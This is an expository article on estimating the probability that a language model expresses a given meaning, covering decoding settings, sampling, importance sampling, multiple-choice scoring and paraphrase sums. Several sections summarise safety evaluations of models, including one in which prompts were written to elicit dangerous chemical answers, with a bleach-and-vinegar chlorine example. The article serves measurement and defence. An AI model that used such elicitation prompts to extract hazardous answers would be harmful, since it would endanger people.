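# Computing the probability that a language model's output carries a given meaning

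## What it means for a language model to output a meaning with some probability

A language model is a program that, given a prompt, computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Surrounding software uses these probabilities to draw one piece at random, appends it and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, each with its own probability. The probability of one exact text is simple to compute, but people usually want to know the probability that the answer has a certain meaning, for example that it names Paris as the capital of France or explains how to commit a fraud. Very many different texts have that meaning, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities.

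*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives a small example. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The first two answers mean the same thing, so the model names Paris with probability 0.9, even though no single text has a probability above 0.5. Real models have far too many possible outputs to list, so researchers have to estimate this total.

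### Strings and their likelihood

Models work on tokens, which are sub-word units such as a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. The set of available tokens, the vocabulary, has between 10,000 and 100,000 members or so, according to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. An output is a string $s$ of tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_T$, the last of which is a special end marker. For a prompt $x$ the model supplies a distribution over the next token at each position, and the chain rule of probability multiplies the chosen tokens' probabilities into the string likelihood:

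$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(s_t\mid x,\,s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})$$

Without the factor for the end marker, the product is the probability that the output begins with $s$. An output that begins with "Paris" may continue as "Paris, Texas". Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) therefore write the factor separately in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*. Aboulalaâ adds that the likelihoods of all finite strings sum to one only if the model is certain to stop eventually. In practice a length limit forces it to stop, and the total must then include the outputs that hit the limit.

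A string can have a low likelihood because the model assigns its message a low probability, or because the message is probable but can be worded in many ways. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) mentions the pair "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents", which describe the same event. The two sentences share the probability of that message, so each can be improbable even when the message is probable.

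### Decoding settings

Deployed systems usually adjust the model's next-token distribution before sampling each token, and the probability of a meaning depends on how they adjust it.

The most common control is temperature. At temperature $\tau$, the software raises every next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Values below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, defines the usual variants: top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a total of $p$, and min-p drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. Top-p and min-p can keep different tokens depending on whether the software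 truncates before or after applying temperature.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with raw scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives each token's probability.

| Setting | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
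| Top-p 0.9 at temperature 1 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9, then temperature 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0 |

A positive temperature leaves every token possible, but truncation gives some tokens probability zero, which rules out every string that needs one of them at that point. An event that is rare under the raw distribution may therefore be impossible under top-p. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so only one output is possible and every meaning has probability 0 or 1. *The Token Not Taken* notes that most software decodes greedily when a user asks for temperature 0.

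The differences can be large, especially at high temperatures. La Rosa reports that typical defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0, and ran thirteen open-weight models at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On a ten-option multiple-choice exam, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six models' accuracy collapsed above 1.0, outside the usual range. The share of their outputs that hit the length limit or never reached an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but they did not state wrong answers more often. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, sampled one model on one prompt and saw no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

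No formula converts a meaning's probability at one temperature into its probability at another. The software applies temperature to each token in turn, before generating the tokens that follow. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that this differs from whole-string sharpening, which raises the likelihood of every whole string to a power $\alpha$ and rescales once. To weight a token, temperature sampling with $\alpha=1/\tau$ sums the likelihoods of all the token's completions and then raises the sum to the power $\alpha$, while whole-string sharpening raises each completion's likelihood to the power $\alpha$ before summing. In a two-token example in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with a token whose continuations are all uncertain have a total probability of 0.308 at temperature 1/2, and 0.213 under whole-string sharpening with $\alpha=2$.

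Changing the temperature can change which meaning is most likely. Suppose meaning M has a single wording with probability 0.4, and meaning N has three wordings with probability 0.2 each, for a total of 0.6. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the token probabilities before renormalizing them. If N's three wordings differ in their first token, N's probability falls to 0.12/0.28, or 0.43, and M becomes the likelier meaning. If they share a first token and differ only later, N's probability rises to 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. Two models that give every meaning the same probability at temperature 1 can therefore give different probabilities at 0.5 just because their wordings branch at different points. A meaning's probability is thus incomplete without the decoding settings, and from here on $p(s\mid x)$ denotes the likelihood under the settings in use.

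### Events and meaning classes

A semantic event $A$ is the set of all output strings that have a stated meaning or property. Its probability is

$$P(A\mid x)=\sum_{s\in A}p(s\mid x)$$

Each string in the sum is one surface form of the event, and statisticians call summing over these forms marginalizing. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, use the same sum for questions such as whether one word will appear before another. $A$ can be any set of strings.

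Nobody can list every harmful answer, so researchers define the set using a judge (a classifier or person) that decides whether each output belongs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a trained classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and count a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. In some of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues check whether an output contains any of three listed phrases. Both groups estimate the probability of "harmful output", but they define that event differently, so there is no reason to expect their estimates to match, even for the same model and prompt. A judge's errors also change the event, because they change which outputs count as harmful.

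A yes/no event divides outputs into two groups, while a full partition by meaning sorts every output into exactly one class, such as Paris, Rome, London or no answer. Such a partition requires "means the same as" to be an equivalence relation, so that every string matches itself, matching works in both directions, and two strings that both match a third also match each other. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent when, given the question, each can be inferred from the other. "Paris" on its own asserts nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." The probabilities of the classes sum to one, but those of separate yes/no events need not, because an answer can be both correct and rude. A yes/no event is enough to measure how often a model does something harmful, while comparing rival answers or measuring how widely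 they vary requires a partition.

Mathematically the two are the same construction. Let $f$ be a rule that gives each string a label. The probability of a label $c$ is

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s:\,f(s)=c}p(s\mid x)$$

and the resulting distribution over labels is the pushforward of the string distribution: the same probability, carried over to a coarser space. With the labels "yes" and "no" it describes an event, and with one label per meaning it describes a partition. Kiegeland and colleagues use pushforwards to turn token probabilities into probabilities of words, where for example two strings that differ only in their spacing count as the same sequence of words. They require $f$ to give every string exactly one label. If some strings had none, their probability would vanish from the total, and if some had two, it would count twice.

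Some strings have more than one meaning. Kiegeland and colleagues cite a string of Chinese characters that can be read either as saying that a ping-pong ball auction is over or as a statement about the sale of ping-pong paddles. We can extend the definition to such strings by letting the label be uncertain. Each string then contributes $p(s\mid x)$ times the probability that a reader would give it the label $c$. This also works when a panel of judges splits seven to three on a string's label.

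### The size of the sum

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, strings of 20 tokens, but nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible likelihood. The number of ways to word a single sensible sentence is a better measure of the difficulty. Suppose a sentence has ten slots, and any of three wordings would do equally well in each. The sentence then has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, surface forms.

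A computer could score 59,049 strings. By the count of Boyd and colleagues, an exact sum takes one next-token distribution per token per string, which comes to about 1.2 million for strings of 20 tokens. The trouble is that the list is incomplete. It leaves out every version that swaps two clauses, opens with a courtesy or adds a reason, and each such change multiplies the number of forms again. A partial list can only give a total that is too low, by an amount that the list itself does not reveal. (A total that is surely too low has its uses, and some researchers search the tree of possible continuations to build one.)

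Even when an answer has only one wording, many outputs can give it if the model reasons in writing first. La Rosa gave models grade-school word problems and used a parser to look for a closing sentence such as "The final answer is 26". The event "answers 26" then includes every chain of reasoning that ends in 26, whether or not it is sound.

The total probability of all possible ways of giving the correct answer is intractable to sum exactly, but it can be estimated, at least when correct answers are not rare and a judge can recognise them. Kuhn and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic in calling it intractable to estimate.

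### Sampling and judging

Let $\mathbf 1_A(s)$ equal 1 if $s$ belongs to $A$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(A\mid x)=\sum_{s}p(s\mid x)\,\mathbf 1_A(s)=\mathbb E_{s\sim p}\left[\mathbf 1_A(s)\right]$$

The sum is an average over the model's own outputs, so we can estimate it from a sample. The Monte Carlo estimate is the share of $n$ independently drawn outputs that the judge places in the event. Surface forms appear in the sample roughly in proportion to their likelihood, including forms that nobody thought of, so no one needs to list or score them to estimate the sum.

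If a meaning has probability 0.5, spread evenly over the 59,049 forms above, each form has a likelihood of about 0.0000085. About fifty of a hundred outputs will express the meaning, most likely in fifty different wordings. The share of outputs that express it will therefore be close to 0.5, whereas the likelihoods of those fifty strings add up to only about 0.0004.

The error is also easy to compute. Write $p$ for $P(A\mid x)$. Each judged output is a coin toss that comes up "yes" with probability $p$, so the share of hits among $n$ outputs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

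$$\text{relative error}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

The number of surface forms does not appear in this formula, so estimating the probability of an event with 59,049 forms takes exactly as many outputs as estimating that of an event with two forms and the same total probability. Rarer events require more outputs. A relative error of 10% takes 100 outputs at $p=0.5$ and 9,900 at $p=0.01$.

If a model outputs a meaning with probability $p=10^{-4}$, a sample of 10,000 outputs contains one with that meaning on average, and the estimate of $p$ has a relative standard error of about 100%. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains none, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 26% chance that it contains two or more, which gives an estimate at least double the true value. Reducing the error to 10% takes about a million outputs per prompt.

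Probabilities this small matter when a model has many users. As Angell and colleagues point out, a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, produce one harmful answer a day on average. They also found that small but nonzero probabilities are common. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them, without trying to trick the models. Under greedy decoding, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1.0, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Such counts depend heavily on the quality of the classifier, because even one false alarm in 10,000 outputs would inflate them. The experiment took over three million outputs per model, but for a request with a probability near $10^{-4}$, the error is still as large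 as the estimate.

### When the sample contains no hit

A sample without a single hit gives an estimate of zero, which is almost certainly wrong for a distribution that leaves every token possible. It does still limit how large $p$ can be. The chance of seeing no hit in $n$ outputs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after $n$ outputs and no hit, one can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $3/n$. If $p$ were any larger, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty.

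So if 10,000 outputs contain no hit, the upper limit on $p$ is 0.0003, which still allows up to 300 harmful answers a day at a million queries a day. Nazeri and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives roughly $3.7/n$. In one experiment, they allowed only 1,000 generated tokens in total and found no hit, which left the upper limit at 0.264, the value the exact formula gives for twelve outputs.

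### Sampling from a different distribution

Plain sampling of a rare event spends nearly all its effort on outputs that turn out to be misses. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing from another distribution $q$, the proposal, under which hits are more frequent, and then correcting for the substitution. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing each term of the defining sum by $q(s\mid x)$:

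$$P(A\mid x)=\sum_{s\in A}q(s\mid x)\,\frac{p(s\mid x)}{q(s\mid x)}=\mathbb E_{s\sim q}\left[\frac{p(s\mid x)}{q(s\mid x)}\,\mathbf 1_A(s)\right]$$

The estimate is the average weight of $n$ outputs drawn from the proposal $q$, where an output in $A$ has weight $p/q$ and any other output has weight zero. A string in $A$ that the proposal produces a thousand times as often as the model does therefore has weight 1/1000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples, as long as the proposal can produce every string in $A$ that the model can. Otherwise, the missing strings contribute nothing and the estimate is too low on average, however large the sample. A proposal with top-p truncation will often fail this condition. Angell and colleagues state the condition for all strings the model can produce, which is stricter than necessary for estimating the probability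 of $A$.

The best conceivable proposal is the model's own distribution restricted to the event:

$$q^*(s\mid x)=\frac{p(s\mid x)}{P(A\mid x)}\quad\text{for } s\in A,\text{ and } 0 \text{ elsewhere}$$

Under $q^*$ every output is a hit and every weight equals $P(A\mid x)$, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But Boyd and colleagues observe that computing $q^*$ requires already knowing $P(A\mid x)$, so practical proposal distributions try to approximate it.

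The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the proposal matches the model's distribution conditioned on the event. Let $p=10^{-4}$ again, and suppose a proposal produces the event half the time, with its surface forms in the right proportions. Every hit then has weight 0.0002, and a hundred outputs give a relative error of 10%, where plain sampling needs a million. Now suppose one form carries half of the event's probability, but the proposal produces it only once in a million draws. The support condition holds and the estimate is still unbiased. Yet a sample of a hundred will nearly always miss this form, so the estimate will be about half the true value, and the weights in that sample will show no sign of the error.

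Computing the weights also requires the likelihood of every hit under the decoding settings used, which outside users of commercial models often cannot get. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature, top-p and log-probability parameters from their requests unless they turn reasoning off, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Users of that model can still sample outputs at OpenAI's chosen settings and judge them, but they have no likelihoods from which to compute the weights.

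## Multiple-choice answers that share probability with their synonyms

The simplest way to give a language model a multiple-choice test is to show it each question without the options, compute the string likelihood of each option as a continuation, and take the most likely option as the model's answer. This requires no sampling and no judge, but it counts only one wording of each option. If the correct option is "computer" and the model would usually write "PC", the probability of "PC" is not added to that of "computer", and a wrong option can be chosen instead.

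Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) gave the problem its name in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model is much more likely to write "bathtub", which is not on the list. They also report that GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "U.S. of A." below "Canada". They conclude that scoring by likelihood favours options with few paraphrases and understates what models can do.

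*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a model with one billion parameters. On a question about ecological relationships, the correct option, "parasite-host", had a probability of 0.015, lower than the 0.027 for the incorrect option "mutualism". The word "parasitism", which was not among the options, had a probability of 0.61.

### Dividing out the wording

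Holtzman and colleagues' correction compares each option's likelihood after the question with its likelihood after a short generic prompt, which they call the domain premise. For questions about everyday knowledge the premise is "? the answer is:", and for questions about causes it is "because". The score of an option $y$ for a question $x$ is its domain conditional pointwise mutual information:

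$$\mathrm{PMI}_{\mathrm{DC}}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The option whose likelihood increases by the largest factor when the question is included gets the highest score. A rare wording has a low likelihood both with and without the question, so its rarity should cancel in the ratio.

A toy example in *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) has a three-word vocabulary in which "dog" and "puppy" count as the same answer. The question is "Who barks?" and the options are "dog" and "cat".

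| Word | Without the question | With the question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog (listed) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| puppy (not listed) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| cat (listed) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

Plain likelihood picks "cat", although the model gives the other answer with probability 0.6. The ratio picks "dog".

It does so without adding up any synonyms. Let $M$ be the set of all wordings that mean the same as $y$. The likelihood of $y$ is the probability of $M$ times the share of it that falls on $y$. If that share is the same with and without the question, as it is for "dog" (one half in both columns), it cancels:

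$$\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_{\text{domain}})}=\frac{P(M\mid x)}{P(M\mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The correction reweights the options but does not compute the probability of a meaning. Even in this ideal case, it gives only the factor by which the question raises that probability. For "dog" the factor is 1.5, and converting it to the correct probability of 0.6 would require $P(M\mid x_{\text{domain}})$, which is another sum over all wordings.

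The factor can also favour the wrong meaning. Suppose we add a fourth word, "mouse", and that without the question "dog", "puppy" and "cat" each have probability 0.2 and "mouse" has 0.4. If the probabilities with the question are unchanged, the ratio for "cat" is now 2 and the correction ranks it first, although "dog" and "puppy" together still have probability 0.6. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, describe this as a competition among questions, in which an option that answers many questions has a high likelihood without any particular one, and the correction penalises it for that.

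### Gains and failures

Holtzman and colleagues tried the correction on 13 datasets, some of them in two versions, with four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3. At every size, it scored best or tied for best on more tests than any other method, ranging from 62.5% of the tests for the largest GPT-3 to 87% for the smallest. The table gives the largest model's accuracy in percent on six of the tests. Its middle column shows a common alternative, which averages the log-likelihood over an option's tokens to avoid penalizing long options for their length.

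| Test | Likelihood | Average per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

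The correction works poorly when an option's likelihood without the question helps identify the right answer, because dividing by that likelihood removes that information. Many wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd sentences even on their own, and many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases.

Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA to test whether competition between wordings explains the gains. The original asks a model to complete "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". The reversed version gives the model each option in turn ("It was 3 AM so") and scores the same continuation, "the bar closed", so different wordings no longer compete for probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" in the original lowered the option's log-likelihood from about −16 to −20, making it about 55 times less probable. The same change in the reversed version left the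 log-likelihood of "the bar closed" at about −12.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason plain likelihood does worse than their correction. Their example is convincing, but the accuracy figures are weaker evidence. All the scoring methods necessarily give identical results on the reversed test, because they differ only in how they compare different continuations. A better comparison is plain likelihood before and after the reversal. Averaged over the eight models, reversing the questions raised its accuracy by 0.7 points, and three models did worse. The correction gained 2.9 points on the original questions. Some of the difference may come from the reversed sentences being less natural, as they suggest, but the test does not show that removing competition accounts for most of the correction's gain.

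### The probability outside the options

Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted to measure competition directly instead of inferring it from accuracy. For each listed option $\ell$, let $G_\ell$ be the set of all strings that mean the same, including $\ell$ itself. They define surface form competition as the probability that falls on unlisted synonyms, summed over the options:

$$\mathrm{SFC}=\sum_{\ell}\left[P(G_\ell\mid x)-p(\ell\mid x)\right]$$

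This sum cannot be computed exactly, but the likelihoods of the listed options limit how large it can be. Let $U$ be the probability left over:

$$U=1-\sum_{\ell}p(\ell\mid x)$$

If no string belongs to two of the sets, their probabilities sum to at most one, so competition lies between 0 and $U$. (No option may be the beginning of another, as "2" is of "200", or the sum may count some outputs twice.) The same reasoning limits the probability of each meaning:

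$$p(\ell\mid x)\;\le\;P(G_\ell\mid x)\;\le\;p(\ell\mid x)+U$$

This also shows when competition cannot change the model's answer. Call the likelihood of the top option $a$ and that of the runner-up $b$. In the worst case, all of the leftover probability belongs to synonyms of the runner-up, whose total is then $b+U$. The top option still wins if $b+U<a$, or

$$U<a-b$$

In Wiegreffe and colleagues' example, "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" and its synonyms would be 0.45. An option with a probability above one half always meets the condition.

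In the parasite example, the four options together had a probability of about 0.06, which left 0.94, far more than the gap of 0.012. The condition fails here, and competition did change the answer. But failing the condition does not prove that competition changed the answer, because the leftover probability may belong to strings that mean something else.

### Raising the options' probability

The simplest way to shrink $U$ is to show the model the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. They showed the models the question alone, the question with the options in a sentence, or the question with a lettered list, for which they scored only the letters. They also varied the number of solved examples in the prompt. The table gives their results on MMLU with one solved example, where guessing would score 25%. The first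 three models were trained only to predict the next token, while the last three had further training, such as in following instructions.

| Model | Options' probability, question alone | Accuracy | Options' probability, lettered list | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2.5% | 33.9% | 97.9% | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 curie | 2.6% | 34.2% | 98.5% | 26.4% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.4% | 38.5% | 98.7% | 41.2% |
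| davinci-instruct-beta | 3.4% | 38.1% | 97.6% | 40.1% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3.4% | 34.2% | 99.4% | 54.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% | 65.3% |

The list moved nearly all the probability onto the options in every model, but two models became less accurate. On CommonsenseQA with four examples, the condition ruled out any effect of competition on 98% of curie's answers to the lettered questions. Yet curie's accuracy was 21%, and guessing would score 20%, so its errors must have had another cause.

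The options' total probability and its division among them depend on different parts of the prompt. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised their total probability from 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the total by only about 3 points but raised accuracy by about 12 points. A model can therefore learn from the list which strings are acceptable answers and still divide its probability among them badly. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that models trained only on next-token prediction may do best when the prompt contains the question without the options, because that prompt most resembles ordinary text.

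A lettered list also changes the event whose probability is measured. The probability of "D" is the probability that the model picks option D from the list. It does not measure how often the model would express that meaning if asked the question without options.

The mutual-information correction almost always helped when the prompt did not show the options. When the prompt showed them, the correction usually hurt the strongest models. For example, it lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy on MMLU questions with lettered options from 63.8% to 54.0% when the prompt included no examples.

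### What researchers have found since

Capable models can now answer multiple-choice tests by letter, but scoring by likelihood remains common for small models and models early in training. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, recommends the correction for three of ten benchmarks when the prompt does not show the options. Of the four scoring methods compared, it worked best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, two thirds of them on ARC Challenge and just over half on CommonsenseQA. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still uses it for the same three benchmarks.

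Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) are less favourable to the correction in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* They compared setups that differed in a single choice, looking for scores that rise steadily during training and are clearly above chance. For models with two billion parameters, scores rose more steadily with the correction in only 18% of comparisons. The correction separated scores from chance better in 66% of comparisons, but in only 17% for three larger models. The researchers prefer dividing the log-likelihood by the number of characters.

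The probability outside the options does not always belong to their synonyms. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted a lettered exam question in a prompt and then asked how many of a hundred readers would answer it correctly: 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. On one set of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B gave the five numbers a median total probability of about $10^{-15}$, because it was about to answer the exam question with a letter. Evaluation software often divides each option's probability by the options' total, which conceals how small that total is. For example, two options with probabilities $2\times10^{-15}$ and $10^{-15}$ become 67% and 33%.

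The resulting forecasts were no better than chance. Across three Qwen3 models, a case where the reader was right got a higher forecast than one where the reader was wrong 49% of the time. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the figure to 62% and put most of the probability on the five numbers. But the ranking can be good even when the total is tiny. When Guo and colleagues had the same models judge whether their own answers to trivia questions were true, the median total probability of "True" and "False" was below $10^{-7}$. The ratio between the two still ranked a right answer above a wrong one 86% of the time.

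Janeiro and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by training two English models on the same documents, one on the original text and the other on a version translated into Spanish and back. On ARC Easy, the models' respective accuracies were 72.3% and 70.0% when each option was scored by its plain likelihood. When they wrote several paraphrases of every option and scored each option by its most likely wording, the accuracies were 70.4% and 70.3%.

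The gap closed because the first model's score fell, which complicates the claim that competition makes models look worse than they are. Paraphrasing only the correct options raised that model's accuracy to 79.9%, but paraphrasing the wrong ones as well more than cancelled the gain. With both paraphrased, 102 of its answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong, so the original wordings had helped it more often than they had hurt it. On the harder ARC Challenge, an English model with eight billion parameters improved from 54.4% to 56.7%, so wording can make likelihood scores either too high or too low.

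## Estimating a message from one target sentence or a set of paraphrases

The least compute-intensive way to estimate how often a model will convey a message is to write one sentence that conveys it and compute that sentence's likelihood, which is the product of its token probabilities. A single pass over the prompt and the sentence gives all of these probabilities. Multiple-choice scoring uses the same calculation, but there the likelihoods only have to rank the options correctly. The likelihood of one sentence is nearly always too low an estimate of the message's probability, because it leaves out every other wording.

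### One fixed sentence

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used fixed sentences to study failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. They wanted to use measurements on 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among up to 90,000. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, a model wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract the answer.

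They measured the probability of a harmful answer in three ways. The first was the likelihood of a target sentence, such as "Chlorine gas can be made by mixing bleach and vinegar". The second was the probability of a keyword in that sentence, here "bleach", given the prompt and the words before it. The third was the share of sampled outputs that contained the keyword anywhere.

The keyword's probability is one factor of the target's likelihood:

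$$p(\text{target}\mid x)=p(\text{opening}\mid x)\;p(\text{keyword}\mid x,\text{opening})\;p(\text{rest}\mid x,\text{opening},\text{keyword})$$

The keyword measure is therefore at least as large as the whole product, and often far larger. Suppose a model that nearly always refuses begins its reply with "Chlorine gas can be made by mixing" with probability $10^{-8}$, and then continues with "bleach" with probability 0.9. The keyword measure is 0.9, although a user would almost never see the answer. Jones and colleagues note that this measure is relevant only when users can write the beginning of the model's reply.

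Sampling also catches rewordings of the target sentence, such as "We can make chlorine gas by mixing vinegar and bleach". Jones and colleagues sampled 100 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 per prompt for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced a hit. With 100 outputs, the smallest estimate above zero is 0.01, so this method cannot measure the tiny probabilities that can be computed for a fixed sentence. The keyword is also a crude test, since a safety warning about bleach would count as a hit.

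Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the target sentences and 0.17 (a factor of about 1.5) for the sampled probabilities. But the sampled probabilities were much larger, their forecasts extended to only 10,000 prompts, and the target sentences had been scored on other models. The results therefore do not show that sampling makes a model easier to forecast, or how much of a message's probability the target sentence misses.

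A fixed target sentence can still be good enough for comparing prompts. If it accounts for the same share of the message's probability on every prompt, the estimates are all too low by the same factor and still rank the prompts correctly. But Jones and colleagues told the model that wrote the prompts to choose a tone, style and perspective for each one, so the share probably varied. For example, a prompt that asks for a pirate's monologue could make the message more likely but the plainly worded target sentence less likely.

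The error also carries over to the risk of a whole deployment. If prompt $x_i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing the message, the chance of at least one occurrence among $n$ prompts is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\quad\text{when the sum is small}$$

If the target sentence accounts for 1% of the message's probability on every prompt, this estimate of the overall risk will be about a hundred times too low. Angell and colleagues call such measures hand-crafted proxies.

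### A single token as the event

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided the problem of rewording by choosing an event with only one surface form. They studied small models with one, two or four layers and looked only at the most likely next token, so each input had exactly one output. The randomness came from the input. They drew its tokens independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often the model's output would be a given token $t$. Writing $D(x)$ for the probability of an input $x$ and $M(x)$ for the model's output, the quantity is

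$$\sum_{x}D(x)\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]$$

This sum runs over inputs and is also too large to compute term by term. But for each input, a computer can check whether the event occurred by comparing two tokens, without adding synonyms or relying on a judge that could make mistakes.

Because the event was simple, Wu and Hilton could also check their estimates. They ran each model on $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and picked tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They then gave each estimation method 65,536 runs. Importance sampling, which uses inputs chosen to make the target token more likely, did best.

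A second approach did not require an input that produced the token. It split the model's final internal state into two parts, treated them as independent, and combined every first part in the sample with every second part. A sample of $n$ inputs gave $n^2$ artificial states, and the estimate was the share of them that would produce the token. This was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton argue that such methods could work where searching for an input that produces the target output is hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability.

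Single tokens are an unrealistic target, as Wu and Hilton acknowledge, because a developer worried about one token could simply block it. The behaviours that cause concern usually take many tokens. They suggest that a judge could define richer events, for example by asking GPT-4 whether the code a model has written contains a bug. If the model's outputs are also random, the quantity becomes

$$\sum_x D(x)\,P(A\mid x)$$

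and each term contains the sum over wordings that the single-token event avoided.

### Adding up paraphrases

An obvious improvement on one target sentence is to score many sentences with the same meaning and add their likelihoods:

1. Write a target sentence and have a person or another model paraphrase it many times.
2. Remove duplicates, and remove any paraphrase that the judge does not place in the event.
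3. Compute the likelihood of each remaining string under the model and decoding settings of interest, including the end marker.
4. Add the likelihoods.

Let $B$ be the set of strings on the final list. Every string in $B$ belongs to the event $A$, so

$$\sum_{s\in B}p(s\mid x)\;=\;P(A\mid x)-\sum_{s\in A,\,s\notin B}p(s\mid x)\;\le\;P(A\mid x)$$

The total is a lower bound because the missing strings cannot have negative probability. This holds however the paraphrases were found, as long as the list has no duplicates and the judge made no mistakes. One wrongly accepted string with a high likelihood can push the total above the true probability.

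Suppose the target sentence has a likelihood of $10^{-9}$, and 1,000 distinct paraphrases have an average likelihood of $10^{-10}$. The total is

$$10^{-9}+1{,}000\times10^{-10}=1.01\times10^{-7}$$

The combined probability of the sentences on the list is about a hundred times that of the target alone. At a million queries a day, the target would appear about once in 1,000 days, while some sentence on the list would appear about once in ten days. Scoring the list takes 1,001 passes of the model, whereas estimating the same probability by plain sampling, with a relative error of 10%, would take about a billion outputs.

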